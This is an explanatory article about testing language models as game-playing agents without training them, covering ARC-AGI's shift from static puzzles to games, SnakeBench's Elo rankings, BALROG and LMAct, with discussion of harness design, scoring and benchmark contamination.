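# Testing language models as agents in games and grid worlds: ARC-AGI, SnakeBench, LMAct and related interactive benchmarks

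## What does it mean to test a language model as an agent without training it?

An interactive benchmark tests an AI system by putting it in a small world, usually a game, where it acts turn by turn. The systems here are large language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the testers do not train them for the game beforehand. The main examples date from 2024 to 2026. In SnakeBench, two models steer snakes across the same board. BALROG is a set of six existing games, from simple errands on a grid to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. LMAct has six tasks, including chess, tic-tac-toe and walking to a target, and testers can first show the model hundreds of recordings of expert play. ARC-AGI-3 consists of new puzzle games without instructions.

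Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error. An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and observes the result. The environment is the world it acts in. Many of these environments are grid worlds, where objects move between cells in discrete steps. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed.

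A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy by playing, often for a very long time. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) took its expert recordings of the Atari game Phoenix from the late stages of an agent's 200-million-step training run. In *LMAct* and the other benchmarks, the policy being tested is instead a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout play.

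### One turn, and then three

A language model only turns a prompt into a reply. To make an agent of it, testers wrap it in software, the harness, which sets the prompt, the memory, the tools and the form in which the model must give its actions. A turn runs like this:

1. The environment produces an observation, such as the positions of all the pieces.
2. The harness turns the observation into text or an image and adds it to the prompt, after any instructions and whatever it keeps of earlier turns.
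3. The model writes a reply, often with some reasoning before the answer.
4. The harness looks for an action in the reply.
5. The environment carries out the action and changes.
6. The harness adds the action and the new observation to the history, and the next turn begins. This goes on until the agent wins, loses or runs out of steps.

The grid world in LMAct has 12 by 12 cells, with a wall around the edge. The player can take at most 25 steps, each up, down, left or right. In one format, the model receives only the positions of the player and the target. One sample observation puts the player at [2, 7] and the target at [6, 2], counting rows from the top and columns from the left, starting at zero. The target is four rows down and five columns to the left, so reaching it takes nine moves.

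The first prompt opens with a short preamble that addresses the model as a reinforcement-learning agent. Then come a line that announces the current situation and the observation itself. Depending on the variant, the prompt also lists the legal moves and asks for brief reasoning before the action. Suppose the model remarks that the target is lower on the grid and finishes with "Action: down". The harness discards everything before the action and passes on "down". With invented replies, three turns might go as follows:

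| Turn | Earlier steps in the prompt | New observation | Model's answer | What the environment does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Player [2, 7], target [6, 2] | down | Moves the player to [3, 7] |
| 2 | [2, 7], down | Player [3, 7], target [6, 2] | left | Moves the player to [3, 6] |
| 3 | [2, 7], down; [3, 7], left | Player [3, 6], target [6, 2] | down-left | Moves the player to [2, 6], after a random "up" |

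The prompt doesn't include an explanation that the first number is the row, but by the second turn the model has evidence of this, because "down" raised that number by one. When a model improves by using material in the prompt, with its weights unchanged, this is called in-context learning.

On the third turn the model outputs a diagonal step, which the game does not have. The harness substitutes a random legal move, "up", which leaves the player eight moves from the target instead of seven. The history in the fourth prompt lists "up" because it records the action that produced each new state. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a model that has not understood the action format can learn it from these random substitutes.

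### What "zero-shot" does and does not rule out

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains no worked examples, and the tester has not trained the model on the task. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of examples, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds. LMAct uses whole episodes of expert play as examples and gives the model between 0 and 512 of them, in prompts of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training that changes the model's weights. A model in a zero-shot test can still gather experience during the episode if the harness lets it keep a record of earlier steps.

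All of these terms describe what the tester does, not what the developer did earlier. For example, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) accepts fine-tuned versions of existing models on its leaderboard and by default evaluates them zero-shot too.

Even when nobody has deliberately prepared a model for a game, its training data usually includes some material about it. Chess, Snake and NetHack have all long been written about online. When ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wanted a Snake game for SnakeBench, OpenAI's model o1-pro wrote the first version in a single attempt from a short description. BALROG's games generate their levels by program, so a model is unlikely to see the same level twice, but this guards only against memorised levels, not familiarity with the game.

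ARC-AGI-3 goes further by requiring every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. Its designers also keep most of the games private. They do this partly because of what happened with the older ARC-AGI puzzles, which are static grids where each number stands for a colour. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name ARC-AGI. The paper takes this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model. It also explains how a developer could cover such a domain without seeing the private puzzles. The developer could have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times.

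An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that the knowledge covered in training still limited the leading models' reasoning. If that is right, a zero-shot score partly depends on how similar the game is to the training data, and a tester who can use the model only through a company's interface cannot check that similarity directly.

### The choices that every such test makes

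Whoever runs the test has to choose how to show the model the state of the world. Paglieri and colleagues describe it in words, for example as a wall five steps ahead, and add a map made of typed characters for the hardest games. In a second condition, they attach a picture of the current state. LMAct's grid world comes as a typed map, as coordinates or as an image. The SnakeBench prompt reproduced in the blog post *Snakebench* (2025) contains a typed board and the coordinates of every apple and snake. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and models get a text version of it. These formats contain much the same information, but some are easier for a model to read than others.

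The benchmarks differ most in what they tell the player. SnakeBench states the rules, the goal and which direction raises which coordinate. BALROG opens with the rules and a list of actions, each with a short description. LMAct leaves out the rules because the demonstrations are supposed to convey them. In its zero-shot condition there are no demonstrations, so the model has to guess the task from the observations and, where the prompt lists them, the legal moves. ARC-AGI-3 withholds the rules on purpose, and the player has to find out what counts as winning. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* gives little guidance beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

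An invalid reply can go unpenalized, waste a step or end the game, depending on the test setup. BALROG tells the model that its action was invalid, plays a default move such as "north" or doing nothing, and logs the error. LMAct substitutes a random legal move, except in its crosswords, where a wrong word ends the episode. LMAct also rejects a sensible action in the wrong format, because copying the format is part of what it measures. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes a harness that tries again after an invalid structured reply, whereas a sample agent in ARC Prize's developer documentation ends the game.

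A related problem in SnakeBench is that a model can give a readable move that kills its snake. ARC Prize could have offered the models only safe directions, but decided against it, reasoning that the test would measure less of the model's own intelligence if more of the developer's went into the prompt.

The least visible choice is how much of the game's history to include in the prompt. From earlier turns, a SnakeBench prompt includes only the last move and the model's stated reason for it. BALROG keeps the last 16 observations, which is few for NetHack, where a full game can take tens of thousands of turns. LMAct keeps the whole episode, so the experimenters could fit only a hundred steps of Phoenix, about six seconds of play.

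ARC-AGI-3 now has two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. One of GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain from such a change.

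A harness can give a model tools as well as memory. The entry that won ARC Prize (2026)'s first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 turns the game state into Python variables, and a small model plays by writing and running code. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the foundation gives models no such tools in its own tests unless it says so.

Benchmarks also differ in what they score. SnakeBench counts wins and converts them into Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. LMAct adds up the rewards in each episode and averages the totals over 100 episodes. BALROG measures progress from 0 to 100. In three of its games, each episode scores either 0 or 100, and in the other three, the score is the percentage of possible achievements the agent earned.

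For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions people needed by the number the model took and squares the result. This fits the view of its co-founder François Chollet that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. In the small grid above, a model that wanders for 18 steps before reaching the target gets the full reward of 1 in LMAct, but the ARC-AGI-3 rule would give it (9/18)², or 25%, if people typically took nine. Models cannot adjust to these scoring rules, since they never see their rewards in LMAct and, as OpenAI notes, are not told how ARC-AGI-3 scores them.

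### Why games, when a list of questions would be simpler

Most tests of language models, including the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, are question-and-answer tests, in which the model gets one input and returns one answer. In a game, each action changes what the model sees next. The model may have to look for information it wasn't given, and its mistakes affect later moves. The chance of failure also grows with the length of the game. A Snake player that avoids a fatal move 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 moves (0.99^100). A question-and-answer test can therefore show that a model has the relevant knowledge but miss a failure to use it, the "knowing-doing gap" that both Paglieri and colleagues and Ruoss and colleagues describe.

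Games have practical advantages over other interactive tasks, such as office work and web browsing, though those are arguably closer to what people want from agents. The program that runs a game also determines who has won, so no human or second model has to judge the result; ARC Prize calls games "easily verifiable domains". BALROG's simulators are light enough to run many episodes in parallel, and new levels take almost no effort when a program generates them. Creating games that differ by more than a rearranged map takes more work. For ARC-AGI-3, the developers set up a small game studio and tested each game on ten people.

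Turn-based grids also take reflexes out of the test and make errors easy to see. Anyone who watches a replay can tell where a snake turned into a wall. ARC Prize publishes replays of the exact runs behind its ARC-AGI-3 results. Examining runs closely can also reveal flaws in the test setup. When OpenAI examined some attempts by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, it traced much of the confusion to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

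### How the four benchmarks are related

SnakeBench, ARC-AGI-3, BALROG and LMAct all use the same loop of observation and action, though only the first two come from the same organisation, ARC Prize. It ran SnakeBench as a side project in early 2025 and wrote that such explorations informed its designs from the third version of ARC-AGI onwards. BALROG and LMAct were developed separately from that work. University researchers and colleagues built BALROG. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built LMAct, and say that they developed it at the same time as BALROG.

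| | SnakeBench | LMAct | BALROG | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | ARC Prize | Google DeepMind | University-led group | ARC Prize |
| View of the world | Typed board and coordinates | Text or image, depending on the task | Text, or text with an image | Text version of a 64 by 64 grid |
| Rules and goal | Both in the prompt | Neither; demonstrations optional | Rules and action list in the prompt | Only that it is a game to win |
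| After a bad action | A collision loses the game | Random legal move; a wrong crossword word ends the episode | Feedback and a default move | New attempt after an invalid structured reply |
| Memory | Last move and its reason | Whole episode | Last 16 observations | The model's own notes, or hidden reasoning with compaction |
| Score | Wins, as an Elo rating | Total reward | Progress from 0 to 100 | Number of actions relative to people |

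## Why did a benchmark of static puzzles turn into games?

François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI puzzles because he disagreed with how researchers measured progress in AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. Chollet, then at Google, thought the field was making the same mistake with video games by building systems that were good only at the games they were built for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles to test this.

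### How to buy skill

Skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence in a human, because a person must learn the game, and the same ability to learn would have worked on many other things. It is much weaker evidence in a machine, because developers can write their own understanding of the game into the program or supply so much training data that the system rarely has to handle anything unfamiliar.

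Chollet gives the example of a program with a lookup table of game situations and a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program could master any video game, but it would fail if the game changed much, and storing more situations from the old game would not help.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Suppose two people with the same relevant knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good, one after ten hands and the other after two hundred. By this definition, the first is the more intelligent learner of that game. A fair comparison has to account for priors (what the learner already knew about the task), experience (the new, relevant information it received while learning) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). Generalisation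 difficulty matters because a learner that only meets situations it has practised doesn't need to adapt.

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average is taken over all tasks *T* in a chosen range. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of doing so. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p* is its probability. The fraction is generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

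Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share that the system effectively contains at the start, and experience is the share that training reveals. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

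If two systems each have priors of 0.2 and a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, the system that needs 0.2 of experience to solve it has a fraction of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The system that needs 0.6 of experience has a fraction of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.75. A system whose developers built in the whole solution gets zero, because it has nothing left to generalise.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Test designers can still use the formula as advice to keep priors and experience small and known, and to make the tasks new, before looking at the score. Chollet offers it as a useful definition of intelligence, not the only correct one.

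### A puzzle with a hidden rule

The puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, follow that advice. Each task shows about three pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and must construct its output, including choosing the size of the grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. Only an exact answer counts. The original rules allowed three attempts, and ARC Prize now allows two.

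Here is an invented miniature, with 0 as the background:

| | Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 4 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 6 0 |

Example 1 fits at least three rules: the coloured cell might slide to the right-hand edge, or the grid might rotate a quarter turn clockwise or flip from left to right. In example 2, sliding would move the 5 into the corner and a quarter turn would move it to the left-hand side, but it stays where it is. The rule is therefore the flip, and the rows of the test answer are 4 0 0, 0 0 4 and 0 6 0.

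Real tasks are harder. In one, a diagonal line has to bounce off red obstacles, and in another the solver must count objects and pick out the most common one. But they assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions people have very early in life: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They require no reading or recall of facts. Each of the original 1,000 tasks has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so developers could not prepare for them.

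He also acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation each task required, or shown that success on the puzzles predicted success at anything else. He thought the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and planned public competitions partly to find out.

### From 20% to 87.5%

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. Its program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into the right output. This was a crude version of an approach Chollet had sketched, and it dominated for the next three years. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although the models had grown enormously in between.

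In 2024, test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each puzzle's example pairs before asking for the answer, brought the private-set score to 53.5%. According to ARC Prize's announcement of that year's winners (2024), the best score in the contest was slightly higher, at 55.5%, up from 33% when the contest opened.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024) then reported scores of 75.7% and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The 100 test tasks were semi-private, meaning that outsiders cannot download them but testers do send them to companies' models. o3 used six samples per task for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one, which took about 172 times as much computing. At ARC Prize's later price estimates, the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with the roughly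 $5 per task it had paid people.

ARC Prize called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, which seems fair, because no amount of extra computing would have given GPT-4 such a score. It is harder to tell how much of the score reflects an ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training set, which is a legitimate use of that set, but the foundation had no version without that training to compare.

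The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. It also gave this version less computing time and tuned it for chat, so we can't tell whether leaving the puzzles out of training caused the drop.

o3's 87.5% score also showed a gap in the 2019 formula, which counts information but not computing. Chollet had mentioned computing cost only as a possible addition. After o3, the foundation required every reported result to include cost. Even without o3, ARC-AGI-1 was nearing saturation, since a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could by then solve 81% of the private set.

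### ARC-AGI-2 lasts less than two years

ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1 in March 2025 and kept the same grids and colours. Its designers had started work on it in late 2021 and, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), wanted fewer tasks that near-trivial methods could solve and a wider spread of difficulty. The new tasks require several steps of reasoning, applying rules in sequence, or reading a shape as a symbol for something else. People spend about 300 seconds on each task on average, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

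The designers also tested the tasks on more than 400 members of the public. The often repeated claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 rests on this study. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the designers kept the tasks that at least two people solved. The study therefore shows that untrained people can solve every task, but it doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of the easier ARC-AGI-1, in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

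At first the new set was hard for models, and the released o3 scored below 3%. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per task. It trained a small model on synthetic puzzles and then again on each test puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that late that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54%, at $31 per task, with added software that made it refine its answers.

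By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. In November, ARC Prize's score table, *Results*, listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three had 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

These models run on their makers' servers, while contestants have to work offline on limited hardware, so the contest result is more surprising. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% on the private set. According to press coverage of the results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, four teams passed that target, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure for the hidden tasks.

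*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running an open-weight Qwen model, separately write and test programs that transform the grids. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A run takes up to twelve hours on four graphics processors. Like the 2020 winner, this system searches for a program that fits the examples, but a language model now writes the candidate programs.

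### Practice on millions of similar puzzles

In its December 2024 post on o3, before ARC-AGI-2 had been beaten, ARC Prize wrote that it had already begun work on a third benchmark that would abandon the 2019 format completely. It has since given two reasons for the change: developers can train on large numbers of similar puzzles, and static puzzles leave out much of what an agent has to do.

The worry about training is a subtler form of the lookup table problem. The foundation thinks practice on similar puzzles has already compromised both static sets. Its published evidence is a Gemini 3 Deep Think run in which the model's reasoning matched numbers to colors: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

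That is strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material and recognised the format. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but not their order would match two digits by luck only once in 90 tries. It is weak evidence of anything more, because the tasks have been public since 2019, along with papers and software that use the same colours, and the model could have learned which digit means which colour from an ordinary collection of web pages. For this reason, ARC Prize judged that the released o3 had probably had some indirect exposure to ARC. Knowing that 3 means green also would not help a model solve a puzzle about reflections.

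In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised scores. Only the developer can properly measure the effect on scores, by comparing a model with a version trained without any ARC-like puzzles. Outsiders could at least present the same puzzles in an unfamiliar notation and see whether scores fell. *PotARCin* (2026) instead tests whether a model that has inferred a rule in ARC-AGI-1 can reuse it in closely related problems.

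Besides the evidence from Gemini, OpenAI confirmed that it trained the first o3 on ARC puzzles, and NVARC won a contest with the help of synthetic ones. Practice therefore probably contributed to the high scores of 2026, though by an unknown amount. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a model trained on millions of practice puzzles would be such a system.

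Still, this is an argument for new puzzles rather than for games. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the private tasks differ in kind from the public ones, and designers could do that with static grids. Games also have the same weakness, since a developer could generate practice games and train on them.

### What a static puzzle leaves out

The stronger argument for games is that a static puzzle gives the solver everything it needs. The examples are on the page and the task is always to produce the missing grid, so the solver never has to decide where to look or what would count as success. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four parts of acting intelligently in a new environment: exploring it, modelling how it works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the steps. Of these, only modelling carries over from the older puzzles.

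Static puzzles also measure efficiency poorly, and efficiency was the point of the 2019 definition. Every solver gets the same few examples, so the score shows whether it learned the rule from them but not whether it needed that many. A correct answer gets the same mark whether it took six samples or 1,024. Cost figures help, but they mostly measure the computing used. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. In a game, the player gathers its own experience by acting, and a tester can count the actions of both people and machines.

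Chollet anticipated much of this in 2019. He listed the benchmark's format among its weaknesses, saying it was too closed, with a single right-or-wrong mark at the end. He suggested letting the solver ask for new test inputs and get feedback on each answer, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. He also suggested taking an AI trained on one video game and measuring how much experience it needed to learn unfamiliar variants. In early 2025, around the launch of ARC-AGI-2, his foundation tested language models on a much simpler game, Snake.

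## What happens when language models play Snake against each other?

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize built SnakeBench, and in early 2025 the foundation published the results of about 2,800 games between 50 language models. In Snake, a player steers a line of cells around a board and eats apples. Each apple makes the line longer, so collisions become harder to avoid. SnakeBench puts two snakes on a 10-by-10 board with several apples.

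In each round, the harness prompts both models for a direction and then moves both snakes at once. An apple earns one point. A snake that runs into a wall, the other snake or its own body loses immediately, however many apples it has eaten. If both snakes survive, the game stops after a set number of rounds. The goal stated in the prompt is to have the most points at the end, but a model that mostly avoids crashing can win many games without eating much.

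### A lucky move to the left

*Snakebench* reproduces a prompt from March 2025 that gives the model the size of the board and a list of five apples. Coordinates start from (0, 0) at the bottom left corner, with the model's snake at (5, 1) and its opponent at (7, 1). The same board then appears in typed characters, with an A for each apple and a number for each snake. The model's last move, its reason for that move, and the rules come next. Finally, the model is invited to think out loud, leave itself a strategy for the next turn and end with a direction.

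The last move was left, from (6, 1) to (5, 1). The model correctly calculated that the nearest apple was at (0, 2), seven steps away, and that going left would also take its snake away from the opponent, then at (7, 0). It rejected going right, to (7, 1), as too close to the opponent's territory. The opponent moved up to (7, 1) in that same round, so going right would have caused a head-on collision. The possibility that the opponent could enter that cell does not appear in the model's stated reasoning. The reasoning does include a suggestion that going right or down might lead out of "safe bounds", though both cells are on the board.

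Because the snakes move at the same time, a player has to consider where the other snake could move next as well as where it is now. *AGI as the Best Gamer* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes a game that ended very quickly in a draw because neither model foresaw that the other would move into its path.

ARC Prize also published part of the reasoning behind a move by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The model's snake was at (3, 4), with an apple directly below it at (3, 3) and the opponent four steps from that apple. DeepSeek-R1 considered the apples, the opponent's position, the other directions and what would happen to its body after eating, then chose to move down. A person would see this move at a glance, but the model reached it reliably by writing out each check. A non-reasoning model does this only if prompted to.

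### How Elo ratings work

ARC Prize ranked the models by Elo rating, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

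A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. OpenAI's o3-mini finished with a rating of 1825 and its older o1-mini with 1672. The difference is 153 points, so o3-mini's expected score against o1-mini is 1/(1 + 10^(−153/400)), or about 0.71 per game. Over 100 games, that could mean 71 wins and 29 losses, or 65 wins, 12 draws and 23 losses.

After a game, each rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

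$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here *S* is the actual result and *K* controls how much a rating changes after each game. With a *K* of 32, a common value in chess, o3-mini would gain about 9 points for beating o1-mini and lose about 23 for losing to it. It would also lose about 7 for a draw, because a draw is below its expected score.

The predicted result of a match depends only on the difference between the two models' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. Ratings would also stay the same if all the models became better at Snake without any of them gaining on the others. A chess player rated 1825 is a good club player, but o3-mini's rating of 1825 in SnakeBench means that it usually beat the other 49 models, many of which played very badly.

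### The results of early 2025

This table gives the top six from ARC Prize's ranking, with the percentages and averages worked out from its totals:

| Model | Elo | Games | Games won | Apples per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1825 | 197 | 79% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1801 | 111 | 77% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1731 | 110 | 64% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1689 | 192 | 69% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1681 | 110 | 57% | 1.1 |
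| o1-mini | 1672 | 192 | 62% | 2.2 |

Together, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 78% of their matches, lost 13% and drew the rest. ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models far outperformed the others. That is fair for these two, but o1-mini, which is also a reasoning model, ranked below three non-reasoning models.

The standard of play was low. Even o3-mini ate fewer than three apples per game. Llama 3 70B won 57% of its games while eating about one apple in each, so it probably won many of them by crashing later than its opponent. ARC Prize reports that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku often died within the first few turns and rarely ate more than one apple. The testers saw enough spatial reasoning for anything like strategy only in GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and o3-mini, and even these models only occasionally steered around obstacles.

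Many of the crashes came from misreading the board. A language model receives the board as a sequence of text tokens rather than as a grid, so two cells that touch vertically can be far apart in the text. Models moved in the wrong direction or failed to detect that their snake's head was running into its own tail. Small changes to the prompt's format could also disrupt their reasoning.

Models also lost track of their plans. A snake might head for one apple and then turn towards another. To counter this, ARC Prize added the model's reason for its previous move to the prompt. In the example above, the prompt includes the plan to go to (0, 2), so the model can continue with it. But each reason stays in the prompt for only one turn unless the model repeats it.

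Sawtell-Rickson noted that the ranking agreed fairly well with standard benchmarks and took this as a sign that games can be an effective test. The agreement is some evidence that the results weren't just luck, but it doesn't show whether Snake measured anything the existing tests had missed. A model that is better at following long instructions and doing small sums would do well on both.

### Too few games to separate neighbours

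Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, so 2,800 games average only 2.3 per pair. ARC Prize also spread the games unevenly. Models played 112 games on average, but o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini each played over 190.

Elo ratings can be calculated from unequal numbers of games, but a rating based on fewer games is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81% over 111 games, counting draws as half. The 95% margin of error on that score is about seven percentage points either way, which corresponds to nearly 80 rating points. Its 24-point deficit to o3-mini is therefore too small to show which model is better, as are the small gaps between the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place. The gap between the top two and o1-mini is more convincing.

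In the middle of the ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower rating than Llama 3.1 405B, even though it won a larger share of its games. Elo would correctly rate Llama higher if Llama had faced stronger opponents. But Elo ratings are updated after each game, so the order of the games also affects them, and with so few games per pair, either explanation is possible.

Limits on how often the testers could call Google's models, even on a paid plan, stopped many games before they finished. ARC Prize does not explain how it treated those games, so the Google models' ratings deserve extra caution. On February 16, 2025, Sawtell-Rickson listed Gemini 2.0 Flash in third place, whereas ARC Prize's published table has no Google model in the top six.

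More games would fix most of these problems. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models play eight games, with 20 matches between every pair in each game. In turn-based games, each model went first in half the matches. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Kaggle's Game Arena runs over a hundred matches for every pair. The cost rises quickly because each move requires a separate reply from a model. At a hundred matches per pair, SnakeBench's 50 models would have needed 122,500 games.

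Elo assumes that skill lies on one scale, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. If that is wrong for Snake, playing more games would not fix the ratings. A cautious model might usually beat a greedy one but lose to a third model that blocks its path, even though the greedy model usually beats the third. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found that most of the real games they examined departed substantially from Elo's assumptions, but that Elo often did better than more complex systems designed to handle such departures. The small number of games is probably a bigger problem for SnakeBench than its use of Elo.

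### The best of a bad field

Ranking language models against each other can't show whether any of them plays Snake well. That requires at least one opponent that isn't a language model. A program of a few lines could avoid moving directly into a wall or a snake's body and otherwise head for the nearest apple. It would never confuse its coordinates, and it might well have ranked first against the models of early 2025.

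SnakeBench's published ranking includes no scripted player as a baseline. The documentation for the project's code, Greg Kamradt's *LLM Snake Arena*, mentions a player that moves at random, but only for testing. Lin and colleagues did include a random player as a baseline. Opponents stronger than a random player already existed. *Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report* (2021) describes a contest in which students wrote bots for a two-player version of Snake with apples. In facha's *llm-food-grab-game*, which uses a similar 10 by 10 board, a simple bot consistently beat the language models its author tried. This was one person's informal tournament with models small enough to run at home, so it is only weak evidence about the models in SnakeBench.

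The same problem remains with much stronger models. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, where models play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War, OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest listed setting, yet Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) instead gives models an hour to write a bot for the same game, then plays that bot against human-written ones. GPT-6 Astra came first among the models but won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots.

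Head-to-head play does have the advantage of no maximum score. As models improve, so do their opponents, and the test can still separate the best from the second best. Sawtell-Rickson points out that this has limits, since players can approach perfect play in many games, after which further improvement hardly shows. Ratings can also record progress from one generation to the next if the older models stay in the pool. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* makes that comparison for chess, where Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table in early 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models.

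### How much of the work does the prompt do?

SnakeBench gives every position both as coordinates and on a text board. A model can find the nearest apple by subtracting coordinates, so it could ignore the board and still play well. ARC Prize found that models needed all this information, including the explanation of the grid, which it saw as a sign of their limitations. It published no scores for prompts with only the board or only the coordinates, so the effect of each is unknown.

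ARC Prize objected to offering models only safe moves because more help makes the game less of a test. The same objection applies to giving them coordinates. It is a good reason to limit help, but it doesn't determine how much to give. With too little help, ARC Prize would have learned only that nearly every model crashed immediately.

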